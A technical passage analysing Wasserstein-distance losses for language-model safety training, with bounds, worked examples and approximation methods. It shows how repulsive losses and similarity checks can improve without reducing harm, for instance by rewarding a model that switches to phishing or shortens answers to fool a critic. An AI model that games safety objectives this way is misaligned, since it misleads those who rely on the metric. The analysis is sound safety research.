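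Taken to its limit, the objection is stronger still. Let $\kappa$ grow until only the harm direction counts, write $h(v)$ for the position of output $v$ along it, and use $|h(v) - h(r)|$ as the price. If the harmful reference $r$ has the highest score of all, the transport cost becomes

$$\sum_v Q(v)\,\big(h(r) - h(v)\big) = h(r) - \sum_v Q(v)\,h(v).$$

The first term is constant, so maximizing the distance is the same as minimizing the model's average harm score, and the transport plan no longer affects the objective. A designer who trusts the score enough to use it this way could train on it directly.

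There is room for a useful compromise between plain cosine and this limit, and the methods in use already rely on some labels. Lu and colleagues selected their unsafe responses with OpenAI's moderation tool, which is a harm classifier, and the push-pull method starts from one set of examples marked safe and another marked harmful. These sets may lack contrast within a topic, such as a refusal and a harmful answer to the same question. Without such pairs, a fitted cost can separate lock-picking from baking but fail to separate safe from harmful answers about lock-picking.

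Pairs of that kind may take little effort to make. With about 50 labelled comparisons per topic, the matrix that Blair and colleagues fitted outperformed an encoder they had retrained on artificial opinion pairs from many other topics. The contrast carried over only partly to topics without labels. The retrained encoder reached 68.6 percent on the real statements, compared with 65.2 percent before retraining and 77.6 percent for the matrices fitted to each topic's own votes and ratings. If harm behaves like political opinion, labels for known dangers would somewhat improve the cost function for a new one, but most of the improvement would require examples of the new danger itself.

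## What closeness to safe text guarantees and distance from harmful text does not

A harm function $h$ scores each output's harm, say from 0 for harmless to 1 for the worst. Developers who train on a transport distance hope to lower the model's average harm, $\mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \sum_v Q(v)\,h(v)$. Suppose the designer has solved the problems of the last section and has a true metric $d$ in which harm changes only gradually. Then a small distance from safe text sets an upper bound on average harm, but a large distance from harmful text does not.

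### A ceiling near a safe reference

"Gradually" means that $h$ is $L$-Lipschitz for some number $L$: $|h(v) - h(w)| \le L\,d(v, w)$ for all outputs $v$ and $w$. Dividing $h$ by $L$ then gives a 1-Lipschitz function, which is one of the candidates in the dual form of $W_1$. The averages of $h/L$ under the model $Q$ and the safe reference $S$ therefore differ by at most $W_1(Q, S)$. Multiplying by $L$ gives

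$$\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[h] - \mathbb{E}_S[h]\big| \le L\,W_1(Q, S), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}_Q[h] \le \mathbb{E}_S[h] + L\,W_1(Q, S).$$

In the earlier three-word example, "bomb" has harm 1, "explosive" 0.9 and "cake" 0. Harm changes most steeply between "explosive" and "cake", which differ by 0.9 in harm at a distance of 0.8, so $L = 1.125$. If the safe reference is all "cake" and the model outputs "explosive" 10 percent of the time, $W_1$ is 0.08 and the bound on average harm is 0.09. The model's actual average harm is also 0.09, so the bound can be exact.

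The argument comes from domain adaptation, where researchers train a classifier on one kind of data and use it on another. *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2017) uses the dual form to bound the classifier's error on the new data. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) uses a transport plan to bound the difference in error between the two kinds of data, by limiting how much the loss can change along each move and adding up these limits. Replacing classification error with harm gives the ceiling above.

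The ceiling cannot be lower than the level of harm in the reference text. If 3 percent of the "safe" examples are fully harmful, a model that imitates them perfectly will reproduce that 3 percent. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) derives a similar bound: a model's unsafe rate changes by at most $L$ times the distance its weights have moved. This bound limits improvement as much as deterioration, so the paper calls it "not a safety certificate". The ceiling also applies to each prompt separately, so it does not cover prompts for which nobody has measured the distance to a safe reference.

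KL divergence also gives an upper bound, and it requires no Lipschitz assumption. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) shows that a model's probability of responding harmfully differs from a reference model's by at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, so a divergence of 0.02 allows a gap of at most 10 percentage points. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) connects the two results through total variation, a special case of $W_1$ that KL bounds from above.

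An embedding metric is worth the extra assumption when the model paraphrases. A model that rewords every safe answer may share no outputs with the reference, in which case total variation is 1 and its upper bound on harm is useless. If the rewordings are an average distance of 0.1 from the original answers and $L$ is 2, the transport bound is only 0.2 above the reference's harm.

The same duality offers some protection against a flawed reward model, the network that scores responses during training or selection. In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) study systems that generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score. They interpret a penalty for leaving a reference model as protection against the worst error in a set of possible reward errors. For a penalty $\beta W_1(Q, S)$, the dual form shows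 that this set contains the $\beta$-Lipschitz errors, and the penalty equals the most that any of them could inflate the model's average reward relative to the reference's. An error that changes abruptly between similar responses can inflate the reward by more than the penalty.

### The ceiling for cosine cost

Most of the language-model methods described so far use cosine distance, which is not a metric. They can still have a ceiling, in a weaker form. Let $C$ be the transport cost between $Q$ and $S$ under cosine distance, which, as noted earlier, equals $\tfrac{1}{2}W_2^2$ for the Euclidean distance between normalized embeddings. $W_1$ never exceeds $W_2$, because the average length of the moves in a plan is at most the square root of their average squared length, so

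$$W_1(Q, S) \le W_2(Q, S) = \sqrt{2C}.$$

The upper bound becomes $\mathbb{E}_S[h] + L\sqrt{2C}$. Because of the square root, cutting $C$ a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 0.0002, lowers the bound on $W_1$ only tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02.

### Distance from harmful text gives only a floor

Replacing the safe reference with a harmful one, $H$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_H[h] - \mathbb{E}_Q[h] \le L\,W_1(Q, H).$$

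If the model's average harm is lower than the harmful reference's by $\Delta$, then $W_1(Q, H)$ must be at least $\Delta/L$. A model therefore cannot become much safer than the reference without moving away from it. But moving away does not guarantee less harm, because the inequality gives only a lower bound on the model's harm, $\mathbb{E}_Q[h] \ge \mathbb{E}_H[h] - L\,W_1(Q, H)$. A larger distance lowers this bound but may leave the harm unchanged.

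Suppose the harmful reference consists entirely of instructions for picking a neighbour's lock, which have harm 1. Refusals have harm 0 and are at distance 1 from the instructions. Phishing emails have harm 1 and are at distance 1.2 from the instructions and 1 from the refusals. These distances form a metric, and harm is 1-Lipschitz in it.

| Model's output | $W_1$ from the harmful reference | Average harm |
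|---|---|---|
| always lock-picking instructions | 0 | 1 |
| always refusals | 1 | 0 |
| always phishing emails | 1.2 | 1 |

A repulsive loss, which rewards distance from harmful text, is lowest for the model that writes phishing emails. The metric meets every condition that the ceiling required, so it is not at fault here. An embedding that mainly tracks topic would widen the gap, as in the earlier example of the refusal and the insult.

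Phishing emails could be added to the harmful reference, but distance from a pool of many kinds of harm can barely distinguish a harmful model from a safe one. Let $H$ be spread evenly over 1,000 harmful texts, each at distance 1 from all the others. A model that always repeats one of them matches a thousandth of $H$, and the other 999 thousandths of its probability must move a distance of 1, so its $W_1$ from $H$ is 0.999. A model that always refuses, at distance 1 from every text in $H$, has a $W_1$ of 1. The two values are almost equal because $W_1$ measures how badly a model matches the whole collection, including its variety. Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each toxic prompt with its own recorded response. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* pools its harmful examples, which come from a public dataset meant to represent harm in general,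 so its repulsive term has this weakness on its own.

For distance from harmful text to guarantee safety, harm would have to fall with distance in every direction. For a single harmful output $r$, this means that $h(v) \le h(r) - \ell\,d(v, r)$ for every output $v$ and some positive $\ell$. Averaging over the model's outputs then gives an upper bound on expected harm, $\mathbb{E}_Q[h] \le h(r) - \ell\,W_1(Q, H)$. But the condition requires every other output to be less harmful than $r$, so it cannot hold around two different harmful outputs at once.

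#### What research on unlearning adds

Removing the influence of particular data from a trained model poses a similar difficulty. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) considers algorithms that receive only the model and the examples to forget. Suppose a learner stores the smallest positive example it has seen. It stores 3 whether the positive examples are 3 and 5 or 3 and 9. After the 3 is deleted, the right answer is 5 in the first case and 9 in the second, but the algorithm cannot determine which case it is in. Unlearning aims to match the model that retraining would have produced, while a safety objective has a different target. Still, the same kind of information is missing from a repulsive loss, because harmful examples do not specify what the model should do instead.

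Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025) show in *Distributional Unlearning* that if the edited training data is at least $\alpha$ away from the unwanted distribution in KL divergence, a predictor trained on it has a log-loss on unwanted data that exceeds the best possible by at least $\alpha$ minus a correction for differences in the inputs. The predictor becomes worse at reproducing the unwanted data. To control what it does elsewhere, they also require the edited data to stay within $\varepsilon$ of a distribution worth keeping.

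The two requirements eventually conflict. For bell curves of equal width whose divergence from each other is $K$, they find that the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is $(\sqrt{\alpha} - \sqrt{K})^2$ once $\alpha$ exceeds $K$. With $K = 4$ and $\alpha = 9$, that is 1. For Wasserstein distances, the triangle inequality has a similar consequence:

$$W_1(Q, S) \ge W_1(Q, H) - W_1(S, H).$$

If the safe reference is at distance 1 from the harmful one and training pushes the model to distance 1.2 from the harmful reference, the model is at least 0.2 from the safe reference, and its ceiling rises accordingly.

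### Rare harm in an average distance

A repulsive loss can also improve without making harmful outputs less frequent. Suppose the harmful reference is a single answer, and the model gives exactly that answer 5 percent of the time. The other 95 percent of its outputs are harmless and at distance 1 from that answer, so $W_1$ is 0.95. If training moves the harmless outputs to distance 1.2, $W_1$ rises to 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14, but the model still gives the harmful answer 5 percent of the time.

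Replacing the harmful answers with harmless ones at distance 1 would have raised $W_1$ only from 0.95 to 1.00. This useful change improves the loss by 0.05, while the useless one improves it by 0.19. When a share $\varepsilon$ of the outputs is harmful, moving the harmless outputs $\varepsilon/(1 - \varepsilon)$ farther from the harmful text improves the loss as much as removing all the harm. That distance is about 0.053 when 5 percent of outputs are harmful and 0.0001 when one in 10,000 is, a shift that a slight change of wording could produce.

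Even a small probability of harmful output matters in practice. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, without trying to get around the models' training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it chose the most probable token at every step, but it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0 percent of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 responses per request. The figure for Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. Angell and colleagues also calculate that if each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harmful output, a million queries a day will produce one harmful output a day on average. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) similarly warns that low probabilities for individual queries can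 add up over many queries.

A loss that pulls the model toward safe text also averages over responses. If the model matches the safe reference except for one response in 10,000, which is harmful and at distance 1, then $W_1(Q, S)$ is at most 0.0001. The upper bound on harm is still correct, but it can certify a harm rate of one in a million only if someone can show that $L\,W_1$ is below a millionth. Distributionally robust methods address a related problem with averages by training against the worst distribution near the data.

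Measuring harm directly is more practical for rare events. Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, in which harmful responses are common, and reweight the results to match the original. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute confidence bounds on the probability of harmful output for a given prompt, and search first through the continuations most likely to be harmful. Their method is especially useful for proving that the probability is at least some small number. Both methods require a judge that can recognize harm, but not a distance measure.

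### How large the Lipschitz constant gets

The ceiling on harm near a safe reference depends on $L$, which depends on the worst pair of outputs. If harm is either 0 or 1, $L$ is 1 divided by the shortest distance between a harmful output and a harmless one. Changing a single word or digit can turn a safe answer into a dangerous one, so this distance may be very short.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a deployed check meant to detect when rewriting changed an instruction's meaning. One test changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9608. The check caught none of 56 edits that broke the meaning, whose similarities ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997. Changed quantities and weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", were among the hardest edits to detect.

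The table converts those similarities into Euclidean distances and shows what $L$ would have to be if an edit of that size turned a harmless text into a fully harmful one. The last column gives the largest $W_1$ at which the ceiling guarantees average harm of at most 1 percent when the reference has no harm.

| Cosine similarity | Distance | $L$ is at least | $W_1$ for a 1 percent ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
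| 0.832 | 0.58 | 1.7 | 0.0058 |
| 0.9608 | 0.28 | 3.6 | 0.0028 |
| 0.9997 | 0.024 | 41 | 0.00024 |

The last two rows require the model to match the reference far more closely than paraphrasing would allow. Frias's collections of edits are small and come from one project. Some encoders did better, and with wording overlap held equal, the two best placed a reversal farther away than a paraphrase about 79 to 90 percent of the time. That is useful for a detector, but it does not lower $L$, because a single close pair keeps $L$ high.

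Embedding models are particularly weak at distinguishing numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 of them questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. The correct answer was closer to the question 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They warn that in clinical notes, blood pressures of 120/80 and 180/110 differ by only a few digits but call for very different responses. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* also notes that cosine similarity does especially badly on small but important changes within large blocks of text.

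Using a neural network as the harm function doesn't provide a usable $L$ either. Self-attention, which combines information from different tokens in a language model, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified self-attention and constrained the weights so that they could prove a bound. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted 21 percent of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4 percent for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy raised the bound to $10^{264}$. Newhouse and colleagues observe that the network operates far from this worst case, so typical sensitivity may be modest, but the guarantee has to use a proven bound.

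A designer could try to avoid the worst pairs by approximating harm with a smoother function $g$, such as a linear score on the embedding, whose $L$ is small and known. Applying the ceiling to $g$ and adding the errors of the approximation gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] \le \mathbb{E}_S[h] + L\,W_1(Q, S) + \mathbb{E}_Q|h - g| + \mathbb{E}_S|h - g|.$$

Rare pairs like "withhold" and "administer" now matter only as often as they occur, which is an improvement. However, estimating $\mathbb{E}_Q|h - g|$ requires someone to judge the true harm of the model's outputs, and anyone with those judgments could estimate the model's average harm without a transport distance.

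### Repulsion as a training signal

Defenders of repulsion can reply that most training losses have no guarantee and many still work. A model that often reproduces known harmful answers has to move away from them to become safe, so the loss pushes it in a necessary direction at the start of training. Harmful examples are also easy to get, since an unsafe model can write them itself. Other parts of the objective limit what the model moves toward. Lu and colleagues train on ordinary prompts at the same time, which discourages nonsense, and harm scores fell in their experiments.

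*Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) argues that training a model only to match safe text is not enough, because the model can be close in KL divergence to the distribution it should keep while still giving significant probability to material it should forget. If 95 percent of a model's outputs follow the safe reference and 5 percent are harmful answers that the reference never gives, the KL divergence from the reference to the model is only about 0.05. The paper therefore adds a second error, measured on text that is likely under the unwanted distribution.

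This supports having a repulsive term but doesn't favour a transport distance for it. Suppose the model reduces its probability of a known harmful answer from 5 percent to one in 10,000, and its other outputs all stay at distance 1 from that answer. The KL divergence from the harmful reference rises from 3.0 to 9.2, while $W_1$ rises only from 0.95 to 0.9999. The transport term contributes most when harmful answers are common or when a loss that counts only exact matches would miss near-copies of them.

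Capping the ground cost makes the signal more reliable. If every distance above 1 counts as 1, the capped distances still form a metric, and moving harmless outputs from 1 to 1.2 no longer raises the score. In the 5 percent example, the score then stays at 0.95 until the model gives the harmful answer less often. The cap helps less with the model that switched to phishing, which now scores the same as the model that refuses. To rank the refusal higher, the objective needs a safe reference or a harm score that covers phishing.

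## Computing the distance: bounds and approximations

Training on a transport cost requires computing the cost and its gradient at every position of every response. Exact algorithms are too slow for that. Ren and colleagues put the running time of standard solvers at order $|V|^3 \log |V|$ for a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens. With 32,000 tokens, that is about 340 trillion operations per position, ignoring constant factors, and the table of ground costs has a billion entries. Cuturi (2013) reported in *Sinkhorn Distances* that solving the problem exactly could take more than a few seconds even with a few hundred outcomes.

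Researchers therefore train on a substitute that is easier to compute, and the kind of substitute they need depends on the loss. An attractive loss needs an upper bound, so that reducing the bound to 0.1 ensures the true distance is at most 0.1. The earlier limit on harm near a safe reference still holds with this bound in place of the distance. A repulsive loss needs a lower bound, because the true distance must be at least as large as whatever value the bound reaches. With the wrong kind of bound, the loss can improve while the distance moves in the wrong direction.

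### A single-token reference needs no bound

In the most common case, the reference is a single recorded token $r$. Only one transport plan is then valid, so no optimization is needed, and the exact cost is the weighted sum $\sum_v Q(v)\,c(v, r)$ derived earlier. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this takes 32,000 multiplications once the costs to $r$ are in memory.

For cosine distance, the sum simplifies further to an exact transport cost of $1 - e_r \cdot m_Q$, where $e_v$ is the embedding of $v$ scaled to length 1 and $m_Q = \sum_v Q(v)\,e_v$ is the model's average embedding.

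Ren and colleagues, who use attraction, and Lu and colleagues, who use repulsion, both treat the reference as a single token in training. In this case, Ren and colleagues' upper bound equals the exact cost, but Lu and colleagues' lower bound does not, although they could have computed the exact cost with the same effort.

### The product plan: an upper bound

When the reference covers several outputs, any valid plan gives an upper bound, since the transport cost is the price of the cheapest one. The easiest one to write down is the proportional plan described earlier, called the product plan, $\gamma(v, w) = Q(v)R(w)$. Its price under cosine distance is

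$$\sum_v \sum_w Q(v)R(w)\,(1 - e_v \cdot e_w) = 1 - m_Q \cdot m_R,$$

because the double sum of dot products factors into a dot product of averages. Ren and colleagues train on this expression. It requires two average embeddings and no table of a billion entries.

Take the three unit vectors from before, A, B and C, at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees. If the model is half A and half B and the reference is half B and half C, the true cost is 0.5 and the product plan costs 0.625. That is a tolerable error, but the bound can also rank models wrongly. Let the reference be half A and half C:

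| Model's output | Product-plan bound | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| always B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| half A, half C | 0.75 | 0 |

An attractive loss built on this bound is lower for a model that always outputs B, which the reference never contains, than for a model that matches the reference perfectly. A repulsive loss built on it would be worse, because it would reward a model for moving from B to an exact copy of the harmful reference.

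Ren and colleagues point out the attractive half of this problem. When the reference is spread out, the bound is lowest for a model that puts everything on the one token with the smallest average cost. They propose replacing the bound with

$$\sum_v |Q(v) - R(v)| \sum_w c(v, w)\,R(w),$$

which is zero when the distributions match. They motivate it as a way of matching average costs, but for a metric it is also an upper bound on the transport cost. To see this, leave the shared probability in place and send each surplus unit to its destination by way of an intermediate stop drawn at random from $R$. The two legs of these journeys add up to the expression above, and by the triangle inequality the direct moves cost no more. Under cosine distance, a direct move can cost up to twice as much as its two legs, so the upper bound is twice the expression.

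### The distance between averages: a lower bound

For a lower bound, start from an arbitrary valid plan $\gamma$ under cosine distance, which is half the squared Euclidean distance. Jensen's inequality implies that the average of squared lengths is at least the squared length of the average:

$$\sum_{v,w} \gamma(v,w)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\|e_v - e_w\|^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|\sum_{v,w}\gamma(v,w)(e_v - e_w)\Big\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\|m_Q - m_R\|^2.$$

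The last step uses the plan's row and column sums. The right-hand side does not depend on the plan, so it is also a lower bound on the cost of the optimal plan. In the example with a true cost of 0.5, the bound is 0.375.

Lu and colleagues published a weaker version, $\frac{1}{2|V|^2}\|m_Q - m_R\|^2$. Their proof replaces each $\gamma(v,w)$ with its square, which is no larger, and then applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality across all $|V|^2$ pairs of tokens. Both steps are valid, but together they divide the bound by $|V|^2$, which is about a billion for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Two average embeddings can be at most 2 apart, so the published bound never exceeds about two billionths for that vocabulary. In training, they drop the constant and use $\|m_Q - m_R\|^2$. This is twice the Jensen bound, which therefore justifies their training loss much better than their own theorem does.

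Subtracting the lower bound from the product-plan bound shows how much the two leave open:

$$(1 - m_Q \cdot m_R) - \tfrac{1}{2}\|m_Q - m_R\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \|m_Q\|^2\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \|m_R\|^2\big).$$

Each term on the right measures how spread out one distribution is. It is 0 when all the probability is on one token and grows as the embeddings point in more varied directions.

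When the reference is a single token, this makes the loss that Lu and colleagues maximize equal to twice the exact cost minus the model's spread, $1 - \|m_Q\|^2$. As a side effect, training rewards concentrated output as well as distance, whereas training on the exact cost would reward only distance. Suppose one model always outputs a token whose embedding is perpendicular to $e_r$, and another is split evenly between two tokens whose embeddings are perpendicular to $e_r$ and opposite to each other. The exact cost is 1 for both, but the loss is 2 for the first and 1 for the second.

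When the reference is spread out, the bound can be 0 even if the model's distribution differs from it. Suppose four tokens have embeddings pointing east, west, north and south. The model gives probability 1/2 to each of the east and west tokens, and the reference gives 1/2 to each of the north and south tokens. Both average embeddings are zero, so the bound is 0. But all the probability has to move between perpendicular vectors, so the true distance is 1.

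*Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) describes the same failure in the energy distance, which compares distances between the two distributions with distances inside each one. With squared distances, it reduces to the distance between the averages. Without the squares, it is

$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|e_v - e_w\| - \mathbb{E}\|e_v - e_{v'}\| - \mathbb{E}\|e_w - e_{w'}\|,$$

where $v, v'$ are independent draws from $Q$ and $w, w'$ from $R$, and it is zero only when the two distributions of embeddings are identical. Half of $E$ is a lower bound on $W_1$. The function $f(x) = \mathbb{E}\|x - e_w\| - \mathbb{E}\|x - e_v\|$ changes by at most twice the distance moved, and the difference between its averages under $Q$ and $R$ is $E$, so the dual form gives $E \le 2W_1$. With the four compass tokens, the bound is 0.41 and $W_1$ is 1.41. A repulsive loss would at least register that the distributions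 differ.

### Sending each output to its nearest reference example

Removing a constraint from a minimization can only lower the minimum, which gives another lower bound. Keep the requirement that the model ships all its probability, but let each reference output receive any amount. Every output then goes to its nearest reference example:

$$\sum_v Q(v) \min_{w:\,R(w)>0} c(v, w) \;\le\; \mathrm{OT}_c(Q, R).$$

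Zhu and colleagues describe a broader family, unbalanced transport, which replaces the constraints with penalties for violating them. Setting one penalty to zero and making the other infinite gives the formula above.

In the A, B and C example, this bound is 0.25, the loosest so far. But for repulsion from a varied harmful reference, the bound is a better objective than the distance it approximates. In the earlier example of 1,000 harmful texts, $W_1$ was nearly the same for a model that always repeats one of them and a model that always refuses. The nearest-example bound is 0 for the harmful model and 1 for the refusing one, because it does not require the model to reproduce the collection's variety.

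The formula works only when the reference is a limited set of examples. If the reference is another model's softmax output, every token has nonzero probability, so each output is its own nearest example and the bound is always 0. The formula can also still miss new kinds of harm, since phishing emails, for instance, may be far from every example in the set.

### The Sinkhorn algorithm

A closer approximation comes from entropic regularization, which adds a smoothing term to the transport problem:

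$$\min_{\gamma}\; \sum_{v,w} \gamma(v,w)\,c(v,w) + \varepsilon \sum_{v,w} \gamma(v,w)\log\gamma(v,w).$$

The second sum is the negative entropy of the plan, and it is lowest when the plan spreads probability widely. Setting the derivative to zero under the row and column constraints shows that the best plan has the form $\gamma(v,w) = a(v)\,K(v,w)\,b(w)$, where $K(v,w) = e^{-c(v,w)/\varepsilon}$. Only the scaling factors $a$ and $b$ are unknown, and the Sinkhorn algorithm finds them by correcting the rows and columns in turn:

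1. Compute $K$ and set every $b(w)$ to 1.
2. Set $a(v) = Q(v) / \sum_w K(v,w)\,b(w)$, so that each output ships the right amount.
3. Set $b(w) = R(w) / \sum_v K(v,w)\,a(v)$, so that each destination receives the right amount. This slightly upsets the amounts shipped.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both sets of totals are correct to within a small tolerance.

For the model that is half A and half B, the reference that is half B and half C, and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the plan after step 2 moves 0.5 from each of A and B but delivers 0.81 to B and 0.19 to C. After step 3, it delivers 0.5 to each of B and C but moves 0.43 from A and 0.57 from B. The mismatch shrinks with each repetition. The final plan moves 0.311 from A to B, 0.311 from B to C and 0.189 from A to C, and leaves 0.189 at B, at a transport cost of 0.594.

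#### Which way it errs

The smoothed plan is valid, so its transport cost is at least the true cost, which is 0.5 here. Cuturi found that on images of handwritten digits, the smoothed plan's cost stayed about 10 percent above the true cost even with little smoothing. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the smoothed plan approaches the product plan.

This upper bound holds only after the algorithm converges. If the algorithm stops right after the first step 2, the plan does not deliver the right amounts, and its cost is 0.377, below the true cost. *Computational Optimal Transport* warns against using such values and recommends a rounding step that turns the unfinished plan into a valid one.

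The scaling factors also give a lower bound. Let $u(v) = \varepsilon\log a(v)$ and $z(w) = \varepsilon \log b(w)$. After step 3, each column of the plan sums to at most 1, so no entry exceeds 1. Hence $u(v) + z(w) - c(v,w) = \varepsilon\log\gamma(v,w) \le 0$, which means $u$ and $z$ satisfy the constraint of the dual problem for general costs. Therefore $\sum_v u(v)Q(v) + \sum_w z(w)R(w)$ is at most the true cost, even before convergence. At convergence, the gap between the two bounds is $\varepsilon$ times the plan's entropy.

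| $\varepsilon$ | Lower bound from scaling factors | True cost | Cost of smoothed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.493 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0.05 | 0.465 | 0.5 | 0.502 |
| 0.1 | 0.423 | 0.5 | 0.519 |
| 0.5 | −0.084 | 0.5 | 0.594 |

The lower bound of −0.084 in the last row is useless, but one more pass tightens it. The pass keeps $u$ and replaces $z(w)$ with the largest value the dual condition allows, $\min_v\,(c(v,w) - u(v))$. This replacement never lowers the bound, and here it raises it to exactly 0.5. A repulsive loss could use the tighter bound.

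Papers differ in what they call the Sinkhorn distance. Cuturi reports the transport cost of the smoothed plan. Na and colleagues include the negative entropy, which makes their value lower than the true cost. Zhu and colleagues add $\varepsilon$ times the KL divergence from the product plan, which makes theirs higher than the true cost. All three use the same plan, but at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the KL version gives 0.610 in the example, while the entropy version gives −0.084 or less.

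The smoothed cost between a spread-out distribution and itself is also generally not zero, so an attractive loss keeps changing the model after it has matched the reference. The usual correction subtracts half of each distribution's smoothed cost to itself, but the corrected value may fall below the true cost. With cosine distance and very large $\varepsilon$, it becomes $1 - m_Q \cdot m_R$ minus the two spread terms, which equals the Jensen lower bound, $\tfrac{1}{2}\|m_Q - m_R\|^2$.

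#### Running it on a full vocabulary

Each repetition takes on the order of $|V|^2$ operations, about a billion for 32,000 tokens. *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* (2017) proves that the method can approximate general transport costs in time nearly proportional to the size of the cost table. But the running time depends heavily on the required accuracy. Zhu and colleagues cite a later guarantee of order $|V|^2 c_{\max}^2 \log|V| / \tau^2$, where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost and $\tau$ is the maximum error. With $c_{\max} = 2$ and $\tau = 0.01$, that is about 400 trillion operations, no fewer than an exact solver needs if we ignore the constants in both formulas.

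Developers run far fewer repetitions than the guarantee requires. Na and colleagues used 10 for a summarization task and up to 50 for dialogue. Their model's win rate against a KL-trained model, as judged by GPT-4, was 33 percent with 5 repetitions, 61 percent with 10, and 54 percent with 30.

They also shrink the problem by allowing moves only between a token and its 512 nearest neighbours, and by keeping only the 128 most probable tokens of each distribution plus the token the model sampled. They lump the remaining tokens into a single entry. With these shortcuts, a training step took only 2.5 percent longer than with KL.

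The neighbour rule suits the attractive loss because forbidding long moves leaves fewer plans to choose from, so the result is an upper bound on the true transport distance. A repulsive loss depends on the lengths of long moves, so it would need a lower bound instead. Counting every move beyond the 512th neighbour as only as long as the move to that neighbour would give one, since it makes no move longer.

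### Projecting onto lines

On a line, optimal transport only requires sorting. When the points have equal weight, pairing the two distributions' values in order from smallest to largest minimizes the total distance or squared distance. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects all embeddings onto many random lines, solves the problem on each line by sorting, and averages the results. For $N$ points in $d$ dimensions and $L$ lines, Zhu and colleagues give the running time as order $LdN + LN\log N$.

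Projection can only shorten distances, so the sliced distance is a lower bound and suits repulsion. It is a very loose one in high dimensions, where a random line picks up on average only $1/d$ of a squared length. We can undo most of this loss. Apply the best plan for $W_2$ to the projected points. Its average squared cost over all lines is $W_2^2/d$, and the best plan on each line can only be cheaper, so

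$$d \cdot \mathrm{SW}_2^2(Q, R) \le W_2^2(Q, R),$$

where $\mathrm{SW}_2$ is the sliced version of $W_2$. Half of the left side is therefore a lower bound on the cosine transport cost. It is always at least as tight as the Jensen bound, because on every line the squared distance is at least the squared difference between the projected averages. For the four compass tokens, it gives 0.36, compared with 0 from the averages and a true cost of 1. A finite number of random lines only estimates the bound, so an unlucky draw could land above it.

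### Training a critic

The dual form of $W_1$ can be estimated without computing a transport plan. A second neural network, called a critic, approximates the function that maximizes the dual objective, and any 1-Lipschitz critic gives a lower bound on $W_1$. If the critic is 1-Lipschitz for the Euclidean distance between embeddings and gives a bound of $k$, the cosine transport cost $C$ is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}k^2$, by the earlier relation $W_1 \le \sqrt{2C}$.

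Under attraction, the critic is trained to raise the distance estimate while the model is trained to lower it. The estimate is also only a lower bound on the distance, so with a weak critic the loss can be near zero while the model is still far from the reference. Ren and colleagues avoid critics partly because a critic-free bound is more stable to train on. Na and colleagues tried a critic in preliminary experiments, but it did not keep their model close enough to the reference.

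Under repulsion, the model and the critic both maximize the same objective, so there is no adversarial game to destabilize training. Every value they reach is a lower bound on the true distance, as long as the critic stays 1-Lipschitz.

This cooperation creates two problems. Suppose the critic first learns that harmful answers are long. The model can then increase the estimated distance by shortening its answers, which makes length an even better cue for the critic, and nothing in training pushes either network toward features related to harm. Under attraction, the model would remove the difference in length, and the critic would have to find another difference.

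The Lipschitz condition is also harder to maintain. Many training methods only penalize a critic for exceeding the permitted slope, and a critic with ten times that slope can produce an estimate ten times the true distance. A repulsive setup needs a strict limit on the slope because both the model and the critic are trained to increase the estimate, whereas in an attractive setup the model is trained to reduce it.

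### Estimating distances between whole responses

The distance between two distributions over whole responses has to be estimated from samples. With a few hundred responses each from the model and the reference, even exact transport is feasible, but the samples may represent the two distributions poorly.

*Computational Optimal Transport* gives $n^{-1/d}$ as the standard rate at which the expected error of a Wasserstein distance shrinks when it is estimated from $n$ samples from each of two distributions in $d > 2$ dimensions. Halving the error takes $2^d$ times as many samples, which is about a million times as many in 20 dimensions. Going from a thousand samples to a million in 20 dimensions reduces the error by only 29 percent. Text embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but the rate depends on the number of dimensions in which the texts vary, which may be much smaller.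 Even 20 dimensions would require too many samples for training.

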